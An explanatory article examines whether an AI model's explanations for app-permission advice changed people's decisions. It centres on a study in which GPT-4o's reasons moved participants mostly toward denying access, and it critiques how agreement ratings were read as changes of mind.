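# Can an AI assistant's explanation move people toward stricter privacy choices? The evidence on AI security nudges

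## What is a security nudge, and why would an AI give one?

A security nudge presents a choice in a way that steers people toward the safer option while leaving every option open. Web browsers, for example, have long warned people about suspicious sites. An AI assistant can write a nudge for a single decision, with reasons that fit the app, the data and the person deciding.

Suppose someone starts a series in a streaming app, and the app asks to use the phone's microphone so it can adjust the volume to the noise in the room. The person taps allow. An assistant on the phone then advises denying the request because the series plays just as well without the microphone, the volume buttons do the same job, and a live microphone also picks up conversation. The person can keep their answer or change it. The assistant's advice to allow or deny the request is its recommendation, and the reasons it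 shows are its explanation.

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, presented this request to participants with Netflix as the app, and participants denied it in 61% of 191 decisions. The advice in the example is only an illustration. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model (a system that generates text), which read each participant's account of their privacy views and denied microphone access in only 19% of cases. The study, by researchers at ETH Zurich and the technology company Huawei, is the main evidence on whether an AI's reasons can change the decisions of people who had disagreed with it.

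### How phone permissions work

An app on Android, Google's phone operating system, can use little beyond its own files without permission. According to the Android Open Source Project, up to Android 5.1 people granted all the riskier permissions together when they installed or updated an app. Since Android 6.0, apps have had to ask for these permissions while running, and the person answers in a pop-up.

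Android still grants low-risk permissions automatically when an app is installed. Google's Android Developers guide, *Permissions on Android*, distinguishes these install-time permissions from runtime permissions, which give access to private data such as location or contacts. An app needs only an install-time permission to change the wallpaper, but it needs a runtime permission to use the microphone, which Google treats as particularly sensitive, along with the camera.

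The pop-up lets the person allow or deny. Since Android 11 it has also offered "Only this time" for location, microphone and camera, which expires soon after the person leaves the app. In the phone's settings, a person can reverse an earlier answer or have the app ask every time, according to Google's *Change app permissions on your Android phone*. Morel and Fischer-Hübner (2023) point out in *Automating privacy decisions* that few people go back to change anything. Apple's iPhones have a similar permission system.

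Android's permission pop-up names the permission but not its purpose, a gap that an assistant could fill. Because Android writes this text itself, Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions* advises app makers to explain the purpose beforehand on a screen of their own. The reasons a person sees, if any, therefore normally come from the party that wants the data. Advice to deny a permission can also have a lasting effect that few users are likely to expect. Once someone has denied the same permission twice, Android stops showing the pop-up, and they have to go to the settings to get the feature back.

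### Why apps ask for more than they need

Google tells developers to request only the permissions the user's current action requires. Many apps request more, sometimes by accident. Developers build apps partly from ready-made code libraries, and an app that includes a library inherits the permissions the library requests. Groschupp and colleagues also cite earlier work on Android in which developers meant to request only the minimum but failed because Google's documentation was inadequate.

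Money is another reason apps ask for personal data. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015), in *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet*, traces much of the commercial data collection online to behavioural targeting, in which companies track what people do so they can show them matching advertisements. Sometimes the trade is open, as in one of the ETH Zurich scenarios, where the language app Duolingo offers three days of its paid subscription in return for the user's contacts. Some requests, like the one for the microphone, serve a real feature that many people could do without.

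AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone by using other software, make the problem larger. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, give the example of an agent booking a flight. It needs a name, a date of birth and a credit card, but a faulty or dishonest booking tool may also get it to hand over a passport number, even for a domestic trip. Asking for permission at installation does not suit agents because nobody knows in advance which data a task will need. Pop-ups also work badly, since an agent that stops to ask at every step is much less useful. Wu and colleagues conclude that an assistant should learn people's preferences and answer permission requests for them.

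### Why people decide poorly

Even without agents, the apps on a typical phone require well over a hundred privacy decisions, according to Spice (2016) in *It's Automatic*, an account of research at Carnegie Mellon University. People stop paying attention long before they have made that many. Zuiderveen Borgesius says they click OK on almost any request that pops up, and also blames status quo bias (the habit of leaving things as they are) and myopia (giving too much weight to what comes first). A myopic person is likely to grant the microphone request because the feature works tonight, while any harm comes later and out of sight. Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025), in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, add that overload can end in resignation, where people stop trying to manage their privacy.

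People also say in general terms that they guard their data but often grant particular requests for it, a gap researchers call the privacy paradox. They can also be stricter than they say they are. Groschupp and colleagues looked closely at the participants whose stated views predicted their decisions worst, and found that some had written permissive statements and then decided restrictively, while others had done the reverse.

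The paradox leaves open what a nudge is for. If people's stated view is their real one and tapping allow is a slip, advice to deny helps them do what they already want. If the tap shows what they care about once a feature is at stake, the same advice pushes against their preference. Both surely happen, as when one person allows the microphone without thinking and another allows it deliberately because they are tired of reaching for the volume button.

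### Nudges, and four ways to help

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word "nudge" its current sense in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They call the setting in which people make choices "choice architecture". A nudge is any part of that setting that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or greatly changing economic incentives, and that people can avoid easily and cheaply. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz give the example of a school cafeteria, where children are more likely to eat food at eye level, or at either end of the line, than food in the middle. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because it removes an option.

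An assistant can try to keep the microphone off in four ways. It can set a default, so that streaming apps have no microphone access unless the person turns it on. Defaults work because people tend to leave them unchanged, and EU data protection law requires privacy-friendly ones. It can recommend "deny" without explanation, which the person has to take on trust. It can add reasons to the recommendation, as in the streaming example. Or it can decide for the person, who may never see the request.

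Actual systems mix these approaches. The Carnegie Mellon assistant asked users a few questions, then recommended settings for them to accept or reject. It also sent daily alerts, for example that an app had passed on their location several times, and left users to judge whether that was acceptable. Groschupp and colleagues discuss a design in which the AI decides the requests it is highly confident about and passes the rest to the user.

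People seem wary of letting an assistant make privacy decisions for them. Xu and colleagues ran focus groups with 26 potential users and 11 experts about an imaginary privacy assistant. The users wanted it to explain its decisions, let them override it, and act only with their approval. These users came from the law faculty of one Dutch university, so they were probably more alert to consent than most phone owners. Morel and Fischer-Hübner conclude that fully automated privacy decisions also almost always conflict with EU legal requirements.

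For a long time, there was little evidence on how people respond to any of these systems. In *AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants*, Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner (2025) reviewed 39 papers from about a decade of research and found that only 16 had tested the assistant with users. They rated 12 of those user studies low or very low in quality. They also distinguish permissions, which the operating system enforces, from preferences such as the browser signal "Do Not Track", which websites can ignore. A changed decision about a permission therefore has a real effect.

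### Is giving reasons a nudge?

An AI assistant's explanation can be a nudge by Thaler and Sunstein's definition. Ethical Systems' *Nudge*, a summary of their book, includes low-cost tools that "alert, remind, or mildly warn" people. A note that an app does not need the microphone is a mild warning that forbids nothing and takes a second to ignore. But the summary also describes nudges as exploiting human psychology, while an argument is supposed to work differently, because the reader can check it. For example, it may be true that a series plays without the microphone, but that is irrelevant to someone who wants the automatic volume. A person who notices this can keep their original choice.

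One way to tell a nudge from an argument is to replace the good reasons with empty or false ones and see whether people still change their minds as often. If they do, the explanation is working as a nudge, through its placement and confident tone. If only good reasons move people, it is working as an argument. Most explanations are probably a bit of both. Even when every sentence is true, a person or model has chosen which facts to include and whether the risk comes before the benefit, and has chosen to show the explanation at the moment of decision.

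It matters ethically whether a nudge works by argument or by influence that people do not notice. An argument lets people judge for themselves, and the usual objection to one is that it is false or one-sided. Unnoticed influence needs further justification, and Morel and Fischer-Hübner mention the worry that privacy nudges undermine users' autonomy.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people make a decision, see the AI's advice, and decide again, so that researchers can tell whether an explanation changed the decision. Psychologists used this two-step procedure to study human advice before it was applied to AI, calling the person who decides the "judge" and the person who gives advice the "advisor". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) dates the surge of AI studies on this model to around 2020.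 *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, counts 20 studies that mainly use such a procedure, about 90% of those it covers.

In a trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them and rated their confidence from one to seven. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language. They had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, which checked that they had read the explanation. Finally, they predicted again and rated their confidence again.

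A switch is a second decision that reverses the first and follows the AI. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) turns it into a rate:

switch fraction = decisions switched to agree with the AI ÷ decisions on which person and AI first disagreed

The switch fraction depends on which decisions are counted. Suppose a person answers 100 requests, disagrees with the AI on 40 of them, and then switches to its answer on 10. The switch fraction is 25% of the 40 disagreements. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes the measure as the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice, and if that means all decisions, the same person scores 10%. Another common measure, the agreement fraction, is the share of decisions that match the advice. This person's final agreement fraction is 70%, including the 60 decisions that matched before the AI gave any advice.

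Following the AI can also be a mistake. *Beyond Recommender* measures overreliance as how often people make the wrong final decision when the AI's recommendation is wrong. This measure works for app permissions only when a request has a right answer. For example, denying the microphone to an app that places a voice call is an error because the app needs it. Whether to let a streaming app listen to the room is mostly a matter of taste, so a person who changes their choice to match the AI's advice has been influenced, but we can't tell whether the influence did any good.

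A weakness of this procedure is that asking people the same question twice can suggest that their first answer was poor, so some people may change their minds regardless of the AI's advice. Ruling this out requires a comparison group that decides twice without seeing any advice. Groschupp and colleagues used only part of the procedure. Their participants decided, read the AI's decision and its reasons, and then said whether they agreed, but did not decide again.

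## What happened when people read the AI's reasons for disagreeing with them?

Participants read the AI's reasons late in a half-hour study by Groschupp and colleagues, which was designed to find out whether a language model could make permission decisions for people as they would have made them themselves. When the model and a person disagreed, the researchers could not tell from the two decisions alone which was mistaken. The person might have tapped allow without thinking, or the model might have misjudged what the person cared about. So the researchers showed people the model's answer with its reasons and asked whether they agreed. They hypothesized that other evidence, including these answers, would support the model in such cases.

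### The participants and their decisions

The researchers recruited English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of the 393 who finished, 307 passed the quality checks. The researchers dropped anyone who didn't promise at the start to give thoughtful answers, and anyone who missed both of two questions that told them exactly which answer to pick. They also dropped people who seemed to have used AI to write for them, either because they pasted an answer or because their number of keystrokes exactly matched the length of the text, which rarely happens when people type and correct their own words. The remaining participants had a median age of 42, with about as many women as men and similar numbers from each country. On average, they rated their knowledge of their phone's permission system at 3.45 on a scale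 from one to five.

Each participant first wrote a privacy statement, a short description in their own words of how they treat personal data. They were guided by four questions about how comfortable they are sharing things about themselves, how they weigh convenience against the downsides of sharing, which kinds of information they feel protective about, and how they decide whom to trust. The researchers mostly kept loaded words such as "privacy" out of the questions and described a range of attitudes so that no answer would look like the right one. Some participants filled in a form, while others talked to a chatbot that could ask follow-up questions. Some answered about their phones, others about sharing in general. Neither the format nor the topic made a statistically significant difference to how well the model later matched their decisions. Writing the statement took a median of about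 eight minutes.

Participants then responded to requests from 14 well-known apps, including WhatsApp, Uber, Tinder, Amazon and ChatGPT, to use the calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. For the first 36 requests, they saw only the app's name and the permission requested, as they might in the phone's settings. They could allow, deny or say they were not sure.

Another 16 requests came with screenshots and a sentence or two describing what the person was doing at that moment. For these, participants could also answer that they would never be in this situation. Otherwise, someone who never phones Uber drivers might have denied microphone access just to say so. Where Android offers "Only this time", participants could choose to allow the request once.

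Two of the researchers sorted the 27 scenarios into three classes. Six were essential requests, where the person is plainly trying to do something that cannot work without the access, such as calling an Uber driver through the app, which needs the microphone. Another six were sensitive requests, which offered no clear benefit or had nothing to do with the app's purpose or the person's current activity. In one of these, the participant likes a post on Instagram and the app asks for the camera. The other 15 were discretionary requests for extra features, like the Netflix offer to adjust the volume. The researchers fixed the expected decision in advance for essential requests (allow) and sensitive requests (deny).

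Participants made 14,682 decisions, about 48 each, not counting the times they were unsure or said they would never be in the situation. They denied 56% of the requests overall, but only 8% of the essential ones. They denied 55% of the sensitive requests, about the same as the 54% they denied of the discretionary ones. Groschupp and colleagues suspect that people trusted the apps making the sensitive requests because the apps are reputable, and overlooked that the requests made no sense. A cautious adviser would therefore have had many chances to disagree with participants.

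The decisions people made in the study did not affect their phones. To partly check whether these decisions matched real behavior, 184 participants looked up their actual settings for up to five of the apps. Of the 472 permissions that their phones allowed and that they had also decided on in the study, they had allowed 365 (77%) in the study. Denied permissions and permissions an app has never requested look the same in Android's settings, so the researchers could not test whether people who denied a request in the study also deny it in real life.

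### How GPT-4o arrived at its advice

While participants worked through the requests, GPT-4o answered the same ones. The researchers told it to act as an expert on app permissions and to consider factors such as the app's purpose, its developer's trustworthiness, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the person could get the same result without granting access. It also received the participant's privacy statement and the scenario, with the screenshots turned into text. It returned a recommendation with a short explanation.

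Two of GPT-4o's instructions affect how to read the results. It was told to "err on the side of caution" when unsure, so its advice leaned toward denying in those cases by design. It was also told to recommend one-time permission only rarely. When it did, it had to explain why a lasting permission would not be better.

GPT-4o wrote its justifications from the statement and the request, without seeing the participant's own answer. Participants who had allowed a request and then read advice to deny it therefore saw a general case for denying, which did not address their reason for allowing it, although the study had asked for that reason earlier. An assistant that knew someone's answer and argued against it might well persuade more people, or it might annoy them.

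### What participants thought of the advice

Each participant saw up to eight of GPT-4o's recommendations with their explanations. The researchers tried to show everyone some recommendations that matched their initial decision, some that contradicted it, and some that differed only on whether to allow or allow once. Contradictions therefore make up 47% of the ratings, although GPT-4o contradicted only about 30% of all decisions. Scenarios account for 29% of the decisions but 68% of the contradictions that participants rated (416 of 611).

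For each recommendation, participants said whether they agreed with the decision and its reasoning (yes, no or not sure), then ticked the reasons for their answer. Because one answer covered both the decision and the reasoning, someone who found the reasoning sensible but still wanted the feature had no precise way to say so.

Participants gave 1,298 ratings on requests they had already decided. In 539 of these, the recommendation matched their decision, and they agreed with the explanation in 536 cases (99.4%), disagreed in two and were unsure in one. The researchers take the two disagreements as a sign that people can reach the same answer as the model from different values, but two cases are weak evidence for that. With agreement this close to unanimous, either GPT-4o's explanations were uniformly acceptable or participants were mostly rating the recommendation itself.

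In another 148 cases, the participant and the model both granted access and differed only on whether to allow it once or permanently. Participants agreed with the model in 114 of these cases (77.0%). The difference mattered little, and they gave up little by agreeing.

In the remaining 611 cases, GPT-4o recommended denying what the participant had allowed or allowing what they had denied. Participants agreed with the model more often (297 cases, 48.6%) than they disagreed (257, 42.1%), and they were unsure in 57 cases (9.3%). Their initial decision clearly still mattered a great deal, since they agreed only half as often as when the model had supported it.

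### Toward denying and toward allowing

The 48.6% figure averages two very different results. The table splits the 611 ratings by the participant's initial decision, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Initial decision | GPT-4o's recommendation | Ratings | Agreed with GPT-4o | Disagreed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Deny | 326 | 195 (59.8%) | 100 | 31 |
| Allow once | Deny | 65 | 42 (64.6%) | 16 | 7 |
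| Deny | Allow or allow once | 220 | 60 (27.3%) | 141 | 19 |
| All | | 611 | 297 (48.6%) | 257 | 57 |

In the first two rows, the person had granted access and the model advised against it. After reading the explanations, participants sided with GPT-4o in 237 of these 391 cases, or 61%. Where they had denied access and the model advised granting it, they sided with it in 60 of 220 cases, or 27%. The shift was therefore mainly from allowing access toward denying it.

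Two of the scenarios show where the two kinds of disagreement came from. In one, the participant searches Airbnb for a place to stay in three months, and the app asks for their location. Their current location is irrelevant to that search, and the researchers classed the request as sensitive. Only 29% of participants denied it, while GPT-4o recommended denying it to 88% of them. In the other, Netflix asks for microphone access, which most participants denied and GPT-4o usually granted.

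Of the 297 cases in which people came to agree with the model, 237 were moves toward denying, about four for every one toward allowing. The ratio is that high because the model gave stricter advice than the person's own decision 1.8 times as often as it gave looser advice (391 cases against 220), and people accepted the stricter advice 2.2 times as often. The model's strictness came from GPT-4o and its instructions, and didn't depend on which cases the researchers picked for rating. Over all 14,682 decisions, GPT-4o denied what the person had allowed in about 19% of cases and allowed what the person had denied in about 10%. The reasons participants ticked and the type of request involved offer some clues to why they accepted stricter advice more often.

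The 48.6% average depends on the mix of advice people received. If they had received equal numbers of strict and lenient contradictions, the same participants' rates would have averaged 44%. If the model had mostly recommended granting access, the average would have been closer to 27%, and the model would have looked far less persuasive.

The 33-point gap between the two directions is too wide to be luck. With 391 and 220 ratings, chance could shift each percentage by five or six points either way, and by somewhat more because one person could supply several ratings. The two percentages would remain clearly apart even if those margins were twice as large.

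Participants initially denied 220 of the 611 contested requests, or 36%. If everyone who agreed with the model had changed their decision and everyone else had kept theirs, participants would have denied 397, or 65%. This is only an illustration, since nobody in the study decided a second time.

### Shares of ratings, not of people

The 611 are ratings, and one participant could give several of them, so the result does not show that about half the people changed their minds. Groschupp and colleagues encourage that reading, for instance where they write that 42.06% "of users" disagreed with the model.

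The share of ratings that favour the model can differ from the share of people who moved towards it. Suppose one participant rates five contradictions and sides with the model every time, while two others rate one each and keep their own view. Five of the seven ratings (71%) favour the model, but only one of the three people has moved. If instead the participant with five ratings never sided with the model and the other two did, only 29% of the ratings would favour the model, although two of the three people would have moved.

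The 611 ratings came from 307 people, about two each on average. Since nobody rated more than eight recommendations, the 297 cases of siding with the model came from at least 38 people and at most 297. So between about an eighth of the participants and nearly all of them sided with the model against their own decision at least once. The actual share is probably well inside that range, but it can't be calculated from these totals.

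The distinction matters to anyone building such an assistant. If half of its contradictions persuade people more or less at random, it will influence everyone a little. But if a quarter of users accept nearly everything it says and others accept almost nothing, it will in effect be deciding for the first group, who would also be harmed most by its bad advice.

### How the researchers used the ratings

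Groschupp and colleagues had asked for the ratings to find out who was right when the model and a person differed, and in the first version of their paper they used them to correct the model's score. For requests without a scenario, GPT-4o had matched 70.98% of people's decisions. Participants had rated 195 of the contradictions in this group and agreed with the model in 107, or 54.87%. The researchers assumed that the same share would hold for all the contradictions nobody had rated, and counted that share as correct:

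70.98% + 54.87% × (100% − 70.98%) = 86.90%

The calculation counts every yes as proof that the model was right and the person only needed to see why. This must sometimes be true. A participant who allowed the Airbnb request out of habit may have realised, on reading the explanation, that the search did not need their location. But a yes can also mean that a fluent explanation persuaded someone to give up a decision that suited them. The formula counts both the same, so an explanation that persuades people to take bad advice raises the model's score as much as one that corrects a careless tap.

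The same result can therefore be read as a measure of either accuracy or persuasion, but we have to assume that the explanations informed people without swaying them only if we read it as a measure of accuracy.

### What changed between the two versions

The researchers first posted the paper on 25 November 2025 and later revised it. The first version includes 1,446 ratings and the revision 1,298. The difference of 148 matches the number of ratings for requests on which the participant was undecided. These participants agreed with the model in 108 of the 148 cases (73%). They had no decision to reverse, so leaving them out is better for studying changed minds. Overall agreement is about 73% with or without them.

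The percentages also differ slightly. In the first version, the researchers wrote that participants sided with the model in 48% of the contradictions, and in 59% of those where they had allowed access and the model advised denying it. The revision gives about 49% and 60%. The data are the same, but the first version cut off the decimals of the exact values, 48.61% and 59.82%. Both versions of the second figure exclude the 65 cases in which the person had allowed access once. Including them gives the 61% above.

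The interpretation changed more. In the first version, Groschupp and colleagues concluded that such models could be "effective security nudges". In the revision, they added a caution about how persuasive the models are. They also added a claim to the abstract that language models "can steer users toward safer behavior", where the original abstract had not mentioned any influence on users. The ratings support the claim of steering, at least for stated opinions. Calling the behavior "safer" goes further, because moving someone toward denial makes them safer only where denial was the better answer, and the researchers had not decided which answer was better for the 15 discretionary scenarios.

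The two abstracts also describe the models' success differently. The first reports "up to 86% accuracy" against the majority of users, and the second says that the models agreed with the majority in up to 86% of cases. The second wording is more careful, since the majority of participants missed the expected decision in two of the six sensitive scenarios.

Press coverage followed the first version and simplified it further. Help Net Security's *AI vs. you*, a trade news report, said that about half of the participants who had disagreed "changed their judgment" after reading the reasons. TecnetOne's *Does AI Make Better Choices Than You?* (2025), a security company's blog post, said that nearly half "changed their mind". Both present a share of ratings as a share of people and treat agreement as a change of mind. Neither mentions that the effect was more than twice as strong in one direction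 as in the other.

Both also warn that explanations led some users to accept unsafe advice, which TecnetOne attributes to the perceived authority of AI. The ratings show that this could have happened in at most 60 of the cases where the AI contradicted people. In those 60, people had denied access and then sided with advice to grant it, and some of the requests must have been harmless or even essential.

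## Did people change their decisions, or only say that they agreed?

Nobody in the study by Groschupp and colleagues decided a second time, so the 61% agreement with advice to deny can be read as a change of mind only by assuming that everyone who said yes would also have gone back and tapped deny. Some would have, but the researchers did not measure the factors that determine how many. Most of these factors, though not all, make the explanations look more effective than they were.

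### What a yes can mean

Someone who gave Duolingo their contacts for three free days of the paid subscription might read that the contacts contain other people's phone numbers, find this a fair point, and still want the three days. If a single question asks about both the decision and the reasoning, many people in that position would probably answer yes, so the result overstates how many changed their decision. The opposite error is also possible, since a person might decide to deny access but dislike the stated reason and answer no. This seems to be rare, because participants almost never objected to the reasons when GPT-4o's answer matched their own.

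Asking people whether they agree can inflate agreement, because people tend to say yes more readily than no, a habit called acquiescence bias. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* measured it in August 2025 by giving people true-or-false statements about election news in a randomly chosen positive or negative wording. For instance, some read that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others that he had not. If beliefs alone decided the answers, people would accept the positive version as often as they rejected the negative one. Instead, acceptance was about 12 points higher on the online panel Lucid and about 5 points higher on a panel with more careful respondents. On the second panel, the effect seemed strongest when people could also answer "not sure", as they could in the permission study.

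Nobody has run this test on the permission ratings, and the effect may differ between opinions about microphone access and half-remembered news. But correcting for a bias of that size would take several points off both the 61% and the 27% who agreed with advice to grant access, so the gap between them would remain.

Researchers often report agreement or preference because both are easy to collect. *SCOPE* (2026) examined how 600 popular apps explain their permission requests and built an AI system to rewrite the explanations. Its user result is that people preferred the rewritten versions 84.6% of the time, but a person can easily prefer the clearer explanation and still make the same choice about the permission.

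### Choices that cost nothing

People who deny a request in a survey don't lose the automatic volume or have to type in a friend's email address by hand. In real life, only denying causes an immediate inconvenience. Because a survey removes this main reason not to deny, it probably exaggerates people's agreement with strict advice more than their agreement with lenient advice.

Real decisions do look more permissive. In *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) questioned people about the permission pop-ups on their own phones. These people accepted 84% of the requests, and denied between 10% (calendar) and 23% (microphone). Participants in the ETH Zurich study by Groschupp and colleagues denied 56%. The difference is large, even though the two figures are not strictly comparable. The ETH Zurich study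 paired every app with all six permissions, while real apps mostly ask for data when they have a use for it.

The field data also give a reason to expect an assistant to have a larger effect in real life than in a survey. People told Bonné and colleagues that they were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they had granted, so they may have granted the other 10% reluctantly. A few good reasons could change those decisions. In a survey, where denying a permission has no consequences, people probably deny many such requests before they see any advice, which leaves fewer for the assistant to change.

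*Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) tested five nudges from earlier field studies, using four kinds of imaginary scenario for each, in 20 experiments with 16,114 people. The scenarios nearly always matched the direction of the real effect, but their estimates of its size varied widely. By that standard, the permission ratings are decent evidence that explanations move people toward denying permissions, but poor evidence that they move three in five people. Even this may overstate the evidence, because those experiments compared people who had seen a nudge with people who had not, and the permission study had no such comparison.

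Groschupp and colleagues name two ways the setting could have distorted decisions. Participants may have concentrated harder than they would on a real pop-up, or they may have been more careless because nothing depended on the answer. Greater concentration would make explanations look more effective than they are for someone who wants to get back to what they were doing, because attentive readers take in the reasons.

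### The check against people's own phones

The study checks participants' answers against real behavior only by comparing them with phone settings. Of the 472 permissions that their phones allowed, participants also allowed 77.3% in the study. If their answers were unrelated to their habits, that figure should have been closer to 44%, the share of all requests they allowed. Part of the difference arises because the permissions people have switched on tend to be sensible ones that anybody would allow in a survey. Even so, the comparison gives some support to their "allow" answers.

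Participants denied the other 107 permissions in the survey, but their phones allowed them. Some of these people may have forgotten an old decision or never looked at it closely. Taken at face value, though, the mismatch suggests, as the field data do, that people's survey answers are stricter than their behavior.

The check cannot confirm "deny" answers, because Android's settings do not show refusals. If a participant denied Spotify their location in the survey and their phone shows no location access for Spotify, they may have refused the request earlier, or they may never have seen it and would have allowed it. The study's main result is a shift toward denying, so it rests on answers that could not be compared with real decisions.

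The comparison also covers only the initial decisions. The researchers collected the settings once, at the end of the session, so they have no record of whether participants who agreed that an app should not have their contacts then turned off its access.

### People who would have changed their minds anyway

People often answer the same question differently the second time, even when they get no advice in between. In *Response Instability in User Experience Questionnaires*, Schrepp and Thomaschewski (2024) had 67 students rate familiar products such as Netflix and Instagram twice, about two weeks apart on average, and excluded cases where something had changed a student's opinion in the meantime. About 10 of 17 answers differed. The scales had between five and eleven points, so many of the changes were small, and a choice between allow and deny would not show most of them. The paper also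 cites research on brands in which only about half of the people who had credited a brand with a quality did so again when asked later.

The students' ratings changed in both directions, and the averages barely moved. Such changes don't cancel out when researchers count switches. With only two possible answers, anyone who reverses a decision that the AI contradicted ends up agreeing with the AI, whether or not its advice influenced them. The contradicted decisions are also probably less stable than the rest, because GPT-4o worked from participants' own accounts of their views. If someone who had described themselves as cautious tapped "allow" in a hurry, the AI would tend to contradict that slip.

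The ratings have the same problem to a lesser degree. Some participants who sided with the model had surely begun to doubt their answer as soon as they saw the request again. If, hypothetically, 15% of the people who had granted access would have changed their minds on their own, the assistant could account for at most 46 of the 61 percentage points.

Participants also never saw a recommendation without reasons. Some may have agreed because an apparently knowledgeable assistant said "deny", and would have done so without an explanation. Crediting the whole 61% to the reasons may therefore overstate their effect, and measuring by how much would require a comparison group that saw only the recommendation.

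### Saying yes to please the researchers

Participants spent about half an hour on the study, including time setting up an imaginary assistant, before the researchers asked whether they agreed with it. Many could guess which answer would please the researchers. Economists and psychologists call the resulting distortion in answers an experimenter demand effect, and they have measured it mostly by telling some participants what the researchers hope to find.

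Experimenter demand, the pressure to do what researchers seem to want, usually has modest effects. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) nudged participants in 11 standard tasks toward what the researchers supposedly wanted. Their estimated bounds on the influence averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or six to seven percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies and estimated an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations, or about ten points on the same kind of question. Its estimates for a new study range from a strong push toward the hypothesis to a moderate push against it, so the average is a weak guide to any single experiment.

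The effect may be even smaller on Prolific, where Groschupp and colleagues recruited their participants. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* told the hypothesis to some Prolific participants but not to others. Those who were told believed it, but their judgments and behavior were no different. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* pressured participants as hard as a dishonest researcher might. The pressure never erased or reversed a real difference, but in the larger online samples it could create a small one where none existed. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this work and conclude that good design normally deals with the problem.

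The permission study was less protected against demand effects than most of those experiments because it asked participants to grade the assistant itself. Participants in the usual demand experiment do a task without being asked about the hypothesis directly. A demand effect of ten points or more would not be surprising in the permission study. However, it would raise agreement with lenient advice as well as strict advice, so it could create the 33-point gap on its own only if it acted almost entirely on strict advice. Participants who thought the study was about protecting privacy, rather than about app permissions, might have felt some extra pressure to deny permissions, but that pressure is unlikely to have been that large.

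### Which ratings the researchers collected

The researchers' choice of which recommendations to show lowered the agreement figure slightly. Participants agreed with 107 of 195 contradictions (55%) on requests without a scenario and 190 of 416 (46%) on requests with one. Most of the rated contradictions involved a scenario, but of all the contradictions that occurred, roughly 3,040 concerned requests without a scenario and 1,300 concerned requests with one. Weighting the two rates by these totals gives 52% agreement instead of the published 48.6%, assuming the rated cases were typical of each kind.

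The effect of letting one person give several ratings is less predictable. Participants whose decisions GPT-4o predicted badly ran into more contradictions, so they could account for more of the 611 ratings. The direction of the bias would depend on whether most of them were people with unusual tastes who resist advice, or people who had described themselves as strict but then allowed everything, and who would readily accept a reminder of their stated view.

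### When persuasion counts as accuracy

In their revision, Groschupp and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from the ratings whether the model was correct or merely persuasive. This undercuts the adjusted score in their first version, which counts a decision in the model's favor if it matched the person's choice or if it contradicted that choice and then persuaded the person. An assistant that recommended allow or deny at random would match people half the time. If its explanations persuaded 90% of the people it contradicted, it would score 50 + 50 × 0.9 = 95%, above GPT-4o's 86.90%.

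The study contains its own test of whether agreement tracks correctness, in the essential and sensitive requests, which had an expected decision.

| Type of request | GPT-4o matched the participant | When it contradicted them, it gave the expected decision | When it contradicted them, they agreed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 91.4% | 88.6% | 36.0% |
| Sensitive | 55.3% | 85.4% | 52.7% |

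When GPT-4o contradicted someone on an essential request, the person had nearly always refused access that the feature needed. The model was right almost nine times in ten, but participants conceded only about a third of the time. That concession rate rests on few ratings, since the study had only about 80 such contradictions. On sensitive requests, correctness and agreement also differed by more than 30 points. Agreement was a poor measure of correctness for both types of request, and here it made the model look worse than it was. If a model were often wrong but equally fluent, agreement would make it look better than it was.

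It is also a mistake to count every match between GPT-4o and the participant as a success. In about 68 of 981 decisions on sensitive requests, both allowed access when the only expected answer was to deny it. The researchers also computed a score for these requests that uses the expected decision in place of the ratings. That score is 93.5%, but GPT-4o denied only 86.5% of the sensitive requests.

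### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could close most of these gaps by asking participants to decide a second time and randomly assigning them to four groups that differ in what they see between the two decisions.

| Group | What participants see before deciding again | What the group helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Asked again | The same request and an invitation to reconsider | Changes of mind that need no advice |
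| Recommendation only | "Allow" or "deny" without reasons | The pull of the AI's verdict |
| Recommendation with reasons | What participants in the permission study saw | What the reasons add to the verdict |
| Reversed advice | The opposite recommendation, with reasons for it | Whether people follow good reasons or any reasons |

The AI would prepare a recommendation for everyone, including the group that is asked again without seeing one. Researchers could then count how many of the decisions the AI would have contradicted in that group were changed by people on their own. Reversed advice contradicts people exactly where the genuine advice agreed with them, so it needs a separate baseline, which is how often the asked-again group changed its decisions on those same requests. If reversed advice moved people as far as genuine advice did, the explanations would be working as nudges rather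 than as arguments.

The second decision has to be a choice between allow and deny, in the same words as the first, with no question about agreeing with anyone. It should also take effect, so participants could decide about apps they already use, and their answers would change the settings on their phones. The reversed group would need protection, since the researchers would be arguing for access they believe to be unwise. They could limit that group to low-stakes requests, and afterwards tell people what had happened and help them restore their settings. The researchers would check the settings again four weeks later. Someone who denied microphone access but turned it back on the next evening would count as persuaded at first, but not at the four-week check.

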